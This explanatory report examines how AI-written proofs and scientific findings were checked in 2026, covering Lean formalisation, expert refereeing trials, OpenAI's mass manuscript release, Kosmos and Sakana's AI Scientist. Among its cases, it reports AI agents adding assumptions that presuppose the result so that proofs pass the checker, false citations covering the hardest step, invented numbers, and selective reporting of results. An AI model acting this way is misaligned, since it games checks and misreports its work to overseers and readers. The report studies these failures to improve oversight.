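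The other definitions do need an expert to check them. One concerns property (T), which restricts how a group can act on certain infinite-dimensional spaces. Lean sorts collections into "universes" by size, and OpenAI's version considers only spaces from the same universe as the group. A specialist in these algebras would have to decide whether that restriction changes the definition's meaning. Reading 223 lines might take an afternoon, but Kallel and El Louadi estimate that certifying them would take days, and very few people know both the subject and Lean well enough to do it.

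### Twenty papers in Lean

*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often AI systems get statements wrong when they translate whole papers into Lean, using 20 research papers in mathematical optimisation. One AI agent wrote the formal statements, another compared them with the source, and others wrote the proofs. All 20 projects compiled with no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

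Four experts in optimisation who also knew Lean then compared the statements with the papers, with two experts checking each paper. They judged 473 of 494 items faithful, or 95.7%. Thirteen papers had no errors, and the 21 unfaithful statements were spread over the other seven. In the worst case, only 18 of a paper's 24 items were faithful. The study's results table adds up to 497 items, which would mean 24 unfaithful statements.

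The procedure could introduce errors. If an agent repeatedly failed to prove a statement and decided that an assumption was missing, the system could add it. Sometimes this restored a condition that the paper had stated elsewhere. In one unacceptable case, the system assumed key facts that the proof was supposed to establish. The kernel accepts both kinds of change, so the number of projects that compile does not show how often the second kind happens.

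A 95.7% rate is high for automatic translation, but the errors may matter more than the rate suggests, because agents add assumptions when a proof won't go through. These additions should be most common where the original claim is false or hardest to prove. The experts needed the source papers to find these errors, and for a new discovery by an AI system, there may be no source paper except one the system wrote itself.

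### Is proof a social process?

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a machine-checked proof nobody can read isn't really a proof. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem because mathematicians read, criticise, simplify, teach and use it. They said computer-checked proofs about programs were too long and dull to go through that process, so they couldn't earn the same trust. DeMillo and Lipton now make this case against AI-written mathematics, with three arguments.

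The first concerns definitions. Under Euler's formula, a solid with V corners, E edges and F faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. The formula fails for a picture frame, where the result is 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside, where it is 4. Mathematicians argued for another hundred years before settling which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI systems to write definitions with similar hidden faults and then correctly prove the wrong theorem.

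DeMillo and Lipton also object that the checker is itself software. In the summer of 2026, people found several bugs that let false proofs through Lean. Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and an independently written checker called Nanoda missed the error too. DeMillo and Lipton add that one false result in a shared library could be used to prove anything.

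Their last argument is that a certificate conveys a single bit of information. Students can't learn an idea or technique from it to use on another problem, and hundreds of unreadable proofs take up attention that mathematicians could give to other work.

The argument about definitions is a good reason to read them carefully, but it doesn't count against checking the proof by machine. Lean might even have helped Euler, because he would have had to define a solid to state his formula formally. If his definition had included solids shaped like picture frames, the formula would have had no valid proof.

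Bugs in the checker are a danger, and Nanoda's failure shows that separate checkers can have correlated errors. But people can fix a bug and recheck every old proof, which they can't do with a referee who missed errors because of fatigue. Two of the checkers that accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis also come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, though those guarantees depend on the hardware and on the definition of a false proof. The social process also fails, as Voevodsky's lemma showed.

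DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. Recent events contradict this. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

Their argument about understanding is stronger. Alpöge admitted that he hadn't yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the proof he released, and three days after its certification other mathematicians proposed a joint project to produce a version people can read. Benjamin Friedman, in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), believes theorems checked in Lean but regards this as an appeal to authority until he has studied the argument himself. That is usually enough for an overseer who has to decide whether a theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants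 to use the method on another problem needs to understand the argument.

Kallel and El Louadi take a position between the two sides. They think machine checking works but has removed a useful side effect of refereeing. A referee who followed a proof line by line also had to understand the objects in it, and would often notice if the theorem meant something odd. When the kernel checks the lines, somebody has to check the meaning separately. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that journals name the person who did so.

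### When the specification has to describe the world

Outside mathematics, the formal statement is usually a specification, a precise description of what a program or device should do. *ProofStudio* (2026) distinguishes verification, which establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, from validation, which checks whether the statement captures the intended requirement. For example, a developer could prove that an encryption program never prints its secret key. But if the specification doesn't cover timing, an attacker might still work out the key from how long the program takes to run.

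Formal methods can rule out whole classes of programming errors for every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. They can also expose mistakes in scientific derivations. Yanahama and Sannai cite a 2026 case in which a researcher found an error in a widely cited physics paper by formalising it in Lean. But a proof assistant cannot check whether correctly derived equations describe nature, or whether a medical measurement captured what the researchers wanted to measure.

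In the diet study, a statistician could prove in Lean that if people with the same recorded income and age don't differ in anything else that affects both their diet and their lifespan, then the adjusted difference in lifespan is the effect of the diet. The kernel could check every step from the assumption to the conclusion, but not the assumption itself, which is about people rather than definitions. Formalising the argument would force the author to write the assumption down, as it did with the magic square, but somebody would still have to collect the evidence for it.

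## What happened when AI proofs of open problems met expert review

In 2026, companies released AI-written proofs of research problems, at first ten at a time and by October hundreds in a day. Mathematicians had to judge them as they came out. Some proofs came with Lean versions, but many had only a written argument for experts to read.

### Ten questions with hidden answers

The first trial used problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research, each of which they had answered with a proof of about five pages or less. They kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February, giving anyone about a week to try the questions. They set no grading scheme, since a question can have several valid proofs and an expert has to judge each new one.

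OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and shared its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said that at least five attempts had a high chance of being correct and that several others were still under review. It had also thought its answer to the second question, in representation theory, was likely correct, but decided it was wrong after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

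The trial doesn't show how often the model succeeds without human help, because OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, and for some questions they picked the best of several attempts. This selection was also a first check, so any wrong proofs that remain will probably be harder than average to catch.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

In June, the organisers ran a stricter test, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They gave four AI systems ten new problems and ran the systems themselves, with no human help and a 24-hour limit. The problems had human proofs of at most eight pages, and several leading models had failed to solve any of them in a preliminary test.

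Thirty specialists graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them. Each solution had two or three referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. When a referee was unsure whether a gap was minor or major, the organisers asked whether a mathematician in the field could be trusted to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost of the run |
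|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem, and other faults corrupted parts of Momus's run. The two most expensive systems mainly call ChatGPT 5.5 Pro many times and check its work. ProofCouncil did at least as well as ChatGPT alone on every problem it answered, but at about 27 times the cost.

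Reviewing the solutions took far more effort than writing them. The referees met for two days, and the editors had settled the grades by the end of the fifth day. If all 30 referees worked both days, they spent 60 expert-days in total, or about one and a half per solution, and each solution was at most 12 pages long. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solutions cost about $12 each.

The referees don't seem to have disagreed much about the grades. Where the editors describe a split, the referees had chosen neighbouring grades. For example, one referee called a solution in computability theory essentially flawless, and another asked for minor revisions. However, referees could ask each other mathematical questions, so their verdicts weren't entirely independent.

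### Where the errors were

The AI systems tended to write out routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest one, often with a citation. On a geometry problem set by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem that it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers. The theorem was essentially the statement to be proved. Guth's paper contains nothing like it, and all three referees caught the error.

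Another citation error was much harder to see. The problem was whether a certain random process could settle into more than one long-run pattern. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a published result as if it held everywhere, which its proof required, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning it can fail on a set of probability zero. The editors thought a non-expert would have struggled to isolate this error. ProofCouncil solved the same problem differently from the human proof, and all three referees rated its solution essentially flawless.

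A false citation is a plausible wrong answer for any checker that doesn't open the cited paper, and even opening it may not show whether the claim is true. On a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of independence, ProofCouncil cited two sources for its main claim. One proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true, but after a lot of work they had only some ideas for proving it. They debated whether the solution should be rejected or sent back for major revisions, and the editors rejected it.

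Some failures were easier to handle because the systems flagged them. ProofCouncil clearly labeled its answer to Guth's problem as partial, and the UCLA system identified the gap in its answer about the random process. An overseer can deal with such answers in minutes.

The referees also found some correct proofs unfit for a journal to publish as written. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz. Two of them didn't cite it at all, though they even reused its labels for points. Checking the same argument in Lean would not have caught the missing citations, because Lean only checks whether a proof is valid.

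### Ten results and eighteen assessments

By August the problems were ones nobody had solved. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented what the company called a selection of results from an internal model. The model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised the main theorems in Lean. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per result but didn't say how many problems it had spent that much on and failed to solve.

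In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 assessments of the ten chapters, written for a review project they had contributed to. In these assessments, they found no confirmed mathematical error still standing in any main result. But the reviewers had checked some chapters much more thoroughly than others, and three chapters had only one assessment each.

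They distinguish four findings that a reviewer might report. A confirmed error is a step shown to be wrong. An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification. An expository omission is a missing calculation that a reader can fill in without changing the claim. "Verification incomplete" means the reviewer didn't check deeply enough to say either way. A report of "no confirmed error" rules out only the first finding.

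How much a partial review lowers the chance of error depends on where the errors tend to be. Suppose one proof in five contains a serious error, and a reviewer perfectly checks 60% of a proof and finds nothing wrong. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere, the chance that the proof is wrong falls from 20% to about 9%. If 80% of serious errors are in the passages the reviewer couldn't check, it falls only to about 17%. The second case may be closer to the truth, since the First Proof referees found that AI systems were briefest at the hardest steps.

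Chapter 8 proves an inequality from Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which limits the size of certain convex shapes. Neither reviewer found an error. One asked for minor revisions, but the other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki class this as incomplete verification and refuse to average the two grades. Lean had accepted the main theorem, so the doubt concerns the written argument. As with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, the Lean proof is enough to establish the theorem if the formal statement expresses it correctly.

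### A false alarm from a missing line

In Chapter 6, a reviewer reported an error that didn't exist. The chapter is about players who play many copies of a game at once. One lemma uses the condition that, given that the players have won some of the copies, their average chance of losing one of the others is greater than some number δ. In the manuscript, the symbol for losing was the symbol for winning with a bar over it. Software that extracted text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewer read a condition about the chance of winning.

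The altered formula reversed the meaning of the condition. Players who are certain to win every remaining copy satisfy the altered version but fail the real one. The reviewer's reasoning about the altered version was plausible and could have produced a valid counterexample to it. The project withdrew the objection after someone looked at the typeset page.

Reviews of written mathematics therefore need checking too, especially when an objection depends on one symbol. An automated reviewer that always reads extracted text could repeat this mistake on every paper where a bar is crucial, and a second reviewer reading the same text would agree with the first.

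### What later mathematicians did with the results

Other mathematicians can also test a theorem by using it or proving something stronger. Chapter 7 shows that, given a grid of points in n dimensions and a target, it is hard to find a grid point whose distance from the target is at most some factor times the smallest possible distance. OpenAI's result covered factors up to n^(1/400), and a later paper by Song extended this to almost n^(1/8). In a hundred million dimensions, that raises the factor from about 1.05 to nearly 10. A tighter approximation is at least as hard to find as a looser one, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's as long as the definitions match.

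Part of the disputed result on Connes's rigidity conjecture has the same kind of support. Critics had questioned whether OpenAI's groups met a required condition. A researcher named Zhou independently built a pair of groups that disproves the conjecture, so it is false even if OpenAI's proof is faulty. But OpenAI claimed an infinite family of such groups, and Zhou's pair doesn't confirm that.

Zhou's work was independent of OpenAI's project but used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models from one company may make or miss the same mistakes. This matters less when the second proof uses a different construction, because the same mistake would have to fit both arguments.

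Mathematicians also complained about credit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports objections to the academic rigour of the August release. Reviewers of Chapter 5 thought its proofs were very likely correct but wanted a clearer account of which techniques were new. An overseer has to check where a paper's ideas came from as well as its proofs, because a paper with correct proofs can still mislead readers about its sources.

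### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given its model about 4,000 problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. About 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, but when Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

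An average result took about as much computing to produce as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Having two or three referees read each of the 722 manuscripts once would take more than 1,100 expert-days at the First Proof referees' pace of a day and a half per solution. That is probably an underestimate, because some of the papers are far longer than 12 pages.

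OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised 14 more, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report. The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and replaced an outdated citation. A spokesperson said OpenAI would fix errors where it could and withdraw papers where it couldn't.

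Three of the 722 papers had been withdrawn, or 0.4%. That figure depends on how hard people had looked for errors and which papers they had chosen to check, so it isn't an error rate. Hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers by then.

One sign error invalidated three papers because the manuscripts build on one another. Leech and colleagues describe a larger case, a 62-page solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions. It claims to prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues were writing. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all three were sound would be about 86%. But the chances may not be independent, because a shared mistake could make several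 papers fail together, as the sign error did.

### Results with and without Lean proofs

A complete Lean proof of the final theorem would remove this worry, because Lean's kernel requires a proof of every result that proof uses. A sign error would either have made the Lean proof fail or appeared only in the written version. OpenAI would have had little reason to withdraw a theorem with such a proof, so the three withdrawn manuscripts presumably had no complete Lean proofs.

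For a result with a Lean proof, the main danger is that the formal statement or a definition doesn't match the intended mathematics. The other 58% of results depend entirely on the written argument and any other unverified papers it uses. Most false theorems will probably come from this second group. The number of corrections wouldn't measure that difference well, because people may also correct a written proof whose theorem Lean has already confirmed.

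Formalising the rest may take much more work than writing the papers did. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the example of OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof had 18 pages, while the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines. The Lean version had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the paper could just cite, because the theorem wasn't in Lean's library. Before the formalisation, nine outside mathematicians had verified the written proof, as The Decoder reported in May. An overseer can get that many experts to check one famous result, but not to check each of several hundred results.

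A company that publishes hundreds of unformalised proofs leaves most of the checking to other people, and this burden also caused resentment. A group of professional mathematicians, whose name translates as the Human Mathematics Association, objected that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI.

### The missing failures

About 9% of the problems OpenAI posed led to a published result. This figure is more useful than the August announcement, which didn't include the number of attempts. But nobody outside the company knows how it chose the 4,000 problems, how many wrong proofs the model produced, or how staff and other models screened them. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

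The number of discarded proofs matters because the more wrong proofs the model writes, the more are likely to get past screening. Suppose the model wrote a plausible wrong proof for each of about 3,600 problems it couldn't solve, and OpenAI's screening let 1% of them through. Then about 36 of the 372 published results, or 10%, would be wrong. If the model had instead admitted failure on nine out of ten of those problems, only about 4 would be wrong, but the published papers would look much the same.

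Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They fixed a list of 68 open Erdős problems in advance, gave five AI systems $300 per problem and counted only proofs or disproofs in Lean. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% (two problems) and the other four scored 0%. The test has a known denominator and accepts almost no wrong answers, provided the formal statements are right. But its scores understate what the systems can solve, because a correct written proof counts for nothing if the system can't formalise it within the budget.

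### How people checked the largest results

The biggest results of the autumn came with stronger evidence than most of the October manuscripts. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm for 3-SAT needs time that grows at least like 2^(cn) in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. To refute it, the model had to produce an algorithm and prove that its running time always grows more slowly than that.

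Lean checked the proof. Running the algorithm wouldn't have been enough, because a few thousand fast runs can show only that it works on those inputs, and the claim is about the worst case for every large n. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers also posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic released its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

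The Lean check and the simpler human proof guard against different errors. Lean can't verify that its definition of running time is the one computer scientists mean, but a person who writes a simpler proof has to use the ordinary definition. That person might miss a gap that Lean would detect. Together, the two checks make an error in the result very unlikely.

People relied much more on machines to check the Riemann hypothesis proof in November, because nobody could read its 17.4 million lines of Lean in the ordinary way. Several separate checkers accepted the proof, and the statement was fixed in advance, so the theorem is as secure as any of the year's results. However, mathematicians learned more about why the Exponential Time Hypothesis fails than about why the Riemann hypothesis holds.

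The November theorem also confirms part of the October release, because it implies OpenAI's result that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. It doesn't cover Dirichlet L-functions, which are related functions for which the October paper proved the same bound.

### How often human papers are wrong

Errors in AI-written proofs are hard to interpret without knowing how often people make errors in their own. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician who also worked on ProofCouncil, describes a recent measurement of this in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Gehrunger and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers on the preprint server arXiv and search for explicit counterexamples. They then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

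| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Clear intention, but the literal statement fails | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error that affects a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In the older group, nearly two thirds of papers had at least a small fault in a stated theorem, and about one in seventeen had a major one. These papers hadn't necessarily been peer reviewed. The true rate of serious errors is probably higher, because a search for counterexamples can't detect an invalid proof of a true theorem, and the model may fail to find a counterexample to a false one.

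The fall from 6% to 1.5% is harder to explain. Only two papers in the later group had major errors, so that group's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. At the earlier rate, about eight papers would have had major errors, and two or fewer would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. The underlying rate probably did fall, but the size of the fall is very uncertain.

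Gehrunger thinks authors had probably begun to run AI checks and fix what they found before posting. The falls in the two milder categories fit this explanation. More recent papers may also contain AI-written arguments whose errors are hard for an AI checker to detect. Over a quarter of papers in the later period acknowledged AI use. But if the checker had missed every major error in a quarter of the papers, the rate would have dropped only to about 4.5%. The checker would have had to miss them in about three quarters of the papers for the rate to drop to 1.5%. The mix of subjects and authors may also have changed.

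These figures don't show whether AI-written proofs are more or less reliable than human ones. OpenAI's three withdrawals came from a day of scattered reading, while the 6% came from a systematic search for false theorems. A fair comparison would require running the same search on both sets of papers, preferably with a model unrelated to the one that wrote the proofs.

### Checking before publication

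AI checking already seems to be improving mathematics. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five were real. One was in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where a proof misdescribed part of the structure of certain functions. The author had wondered for some time whether that calculation was right.

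All five of the AI's flags were correct, which is encouraging, but a checker whose flags were right only 55% of the time would still get five out of five about one time in twenty. The test also doesn't show how many errors the AI missed in the other papers. That matters less to someone revising a draft, because finding a real error in an hour is useful even if others remain.

Correcting old papers may be harder than finding their errors. Castillo-Ramirez notes that mathematicians rarely publish corrections and that specialists often know which results to avoid. Newcomers without that knowledge can rely on a wrong result, as can an AI system that builds on a published lemma without checking it.

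Gehrunger recommends checking manuscripts with AI before posting them, and checking one's older papers too. This should reduce errors, but it makes a later check with the same model less informative. If an author has already fixed everything the model flagged, an editor who runs it again will usually get a clean report whether or not the paper is right. The editor would learn more by asking a specialist to read the hardest step.

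## AI systems in laboratory and data science, and how their findings were checked

A biologist can test an AI-designed protein without following the reasoning behind the design. A laboratory makes the protein, mixes it with its target and measures whether the two stick together. Few scientific claims can be tested that quickly. For most, experts have to read the analysis, and sometimes they can only judge whether the work is worth doing.

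### Protein designs that a laboratory sorted

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) described general-purpose models that design proteins using reasoning and code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and proposed small proteins that might bind to them. The protein company Onava made and tested 322 designs and detected binding in 35, or 10.9%.

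Almost nine in ten candidates failed, but that did little harm because the overseer needed only some proteins that bind, and the laboratory test identified them. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), specialised biology models supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's designs and chose which candidates went to the laboratory, so the 10.9% success rate isn't GPT-6.2's alone.

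*OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 hits for the target IL-17A but only one for TrkA. A lone hit is weaker evidence of binding than one of eighteen, because false positives make up a larger share of hits when few designs bind. Suppose the test detects 90% of real binders and wrongly reports binding for 2% of other designs. If 10% of the designs for a target bind, 83% of the positive results are real, but if only 1% bind, 31% are. Repeating the test on the positives would raise the 31% to about 95% if its errors are independent. A protein that sticks to the equipment might pass both times, so a different kind of test would be safer.

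OpenAI's comparisons with RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, gave mixed results. The original RFdiffusion paper reported that 19% of designs bound in the laboratory, nearly twice OpenAI's rate, although the two figures come from separate experiments. On MotifBench, which scores designs by computer, an internal OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8%, but GPT-6.2, the model whose designs Onava tested, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. OpenAI also warned that memorised examples may have affected some of its benchmark results.

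In a second experiment, the models wrote new sequences for existing antibody structures. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 128 (70%) bound, as did 179 (66%) of 272 fragments based on therapeutic antibodies. The base rate was much higher than in the first experiment, probably because the models started from structures already known to bind.

Binding is only the first thing a medicine needs, and as oaoage notes, tests of specificity, stability, biological activity and safety come later. A protein that binds its target and fifty other proteins would pass Onava's test but could be useless or dangerous as a drug. A Lean theorem can similarly fall short of the claim a company advertises, but checking that takes a careful reading, while checking whether a protein works as a drug takes years of experiments.

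### Kosmos and the drop at interpretation

Systems that analyse data and write up the results are harder to check. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that receives a dataset and a broad question and works for up to twelve hours. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. By the developers' own estimate, an expert would need about four months to do the same reading and analysis, so nobody is likely to check a run by repeating it.

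Mitchener and colleagues instead checked a sample of 102 statements from three reports by asking scientists whether each was right. The scientists couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, so they had to run their own analysis or search the literature. This made them less likely to be won over by a persuasive but faulty analysis. They supported 79.4% of the statements. The counts below are calculated from the total of 102 and the percentages the paper gives for each type of statement.

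| Basis of the statement | Supported | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Scientific literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |

Kosmos's statements about data and literature were about equally accurate, but its synthesis statements, which interpreted both, were much less accurate. There were only 19 synthesis statements, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. If the statements were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in fifty. But they came from only three reports, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker.

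In one published case, Kosmos drew a doubtful conclusion from a good analysis. It analysed data on chemicals in the brains of 17 mice, from an experiment on why cooling protects the brain from injury. Its estimates for the fifteen most altered chemicals almost exactly matched those of the human team, which hadn't yet published them. Kosmos then concluded that the cooled brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making more from scratch. But the data recorded only how much of each chemical was present, and amounts alone can't establish how fast a chemical is being made or used up. Mitchener and colleagues accept that this part of the conclusion isn't definitive.

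They suspect that Kosmos often treats a statistically significant result as a scientifically important one, and evaluators noticed that it makes claims that are too strong. Each discovery it writes up contains about 25 claims, of which about five would be wrong at its overall accuracy. An overseer who checked 25 claims at random and found 20 correct could still be wrong to accept the discovery, because the most interesting claim is often a synthesis and may be one of the wrong ones.

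The scoring also didn't cover whether Kosmos had chosen a sensible analysis. Kosmos tends to invent unusual measures that are statistically sound but hard to interpret, and a scientist could reproduce a result based on one and mark it "supported" without learning anything useful.

The seven discoveries in the paper are a selection, and people helped shape at least one of them. In a study of proteins in Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but the researchers preferred its account from cycle 8 and rewrote the titles and summaries before it produced the final report. To test the claim that a group of proteins began to decline faster at a particular point, they had Kosmos's data-analysis agent examine the same data five more times, and all five runs supported the claim. Another check used a method adapted from a different part of Kosmos's output. These checks could easily share an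 error with the original analysis. The researchers also used an outside dataset, which is a better test because it can't repeat a fault in the original measurements.

### When the AI system writes the paper

The Japanese company Sakana built the AI Scientist, which proposes machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025) audited an early version and found that coding errors caused 42% of the experiments to fail. Some of the manuscripts contained invented numbers, and the system wrongly classed established techniques as new. A crashed experiment is easy to notice, but catching an invented number requires comparing the paper with the records of the run. Each paper cost $6 to $15 to produce, far less than paying an expert to make that comparison.

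That system is old now, and newer ones make fewer crude mistakes, but some of the remaining errors can't be seen in the paper. If an AI system tests twenty useless methods at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. A paper that reports only that method could look exactly like an honest report of a single experiment. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined AI Scientist systems for this and other hidden flaws, such as test data leaking into training. They found that a checker with the code and logs detected such flaws far more effectively than one with only the final paper.

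People can also misread the logs. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* presents three cases from the organisation Arcadia Impact in which AI agents did research on AI safety. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, written in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often formed a biased or incorrect impression. An overseer should demand the full record, but also needs time or better tools to understand it.

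### How many errors reviewers find

Papers written by people can also contain plausible errors, and journals rely on peer reviewers to catch them. Schroter, Black and colleagues tested how well reviewers do this in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008). They inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*. On the first paper, reviewers reported an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. Training made little difference, and the average for the third paper was still only about three.

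If two reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, both would miss about half of the errors. The true share is probably higher, because reviewers tend to find the same errors. They most often noticed biased randomisation, a faulty way of assigning patients to treatments.

These figures may understate how well reviewers decide what to publish, because a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can recommend rejection without listing eight more. But the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection, whose mistakes would let a bad paper through, found fewer errors, and fewer than 40% of them reported the biased randomisation.

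*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test of whether AI models can find errors in published papers. It uses 83 papers containing 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched a known error. An editor would have had to check about sixteen reports for each match. When a model read the same paper several times, it rarely found the same error again.

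Later that year, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) got a much better result in *To Err Is Human*. They used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas or calculations. Human experts examined 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83%. Part of the improvement comes from the scoring, because SPOT counts a real error as a false alarm if nobody had recorded it before, whereas these experts judged whether each reported mistake was real. Objective mistakes are also easier to confirm than a bad choice of comparison group.

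A mathematician can often settle a reported error with one counterexample, as in the searches described in the last section, but an editor may need the raw data or a new study to check an AI-generated objection that a medical study measured the wrong thing.

### Choosing between research proposals

Sometimes a decision has to be made before there is anything to rerun or reread. A laboratory with ten proposals and money for two, for example, has to decide which two are most promising. In AI safety this is a fuzzy task, and Bowkis and colleagues fear that such tasks could lead automated research to misleading conclusions even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it.

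In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can make such choices. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often two researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal.

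| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so on a typical pair of proposals, one researcher's preference barely predicted another's. Discussion helped only when researchers were already confident, and that group included just 65 comparisons.

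Recordings of the discussions suggest why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading could fix those. But 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from differences in how much weight researchers gave to importance, novelty and practicality. Experiments might eventually settle the disagreements about facts, but those about weighting may have no right answer.

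The final test therefore uses only the clearest cases. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals if one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal as the confident researcher an estimated 77% of the time, and this is the human figure to compare with the models. It measures agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody carried out the research to see which proposals succeeded.

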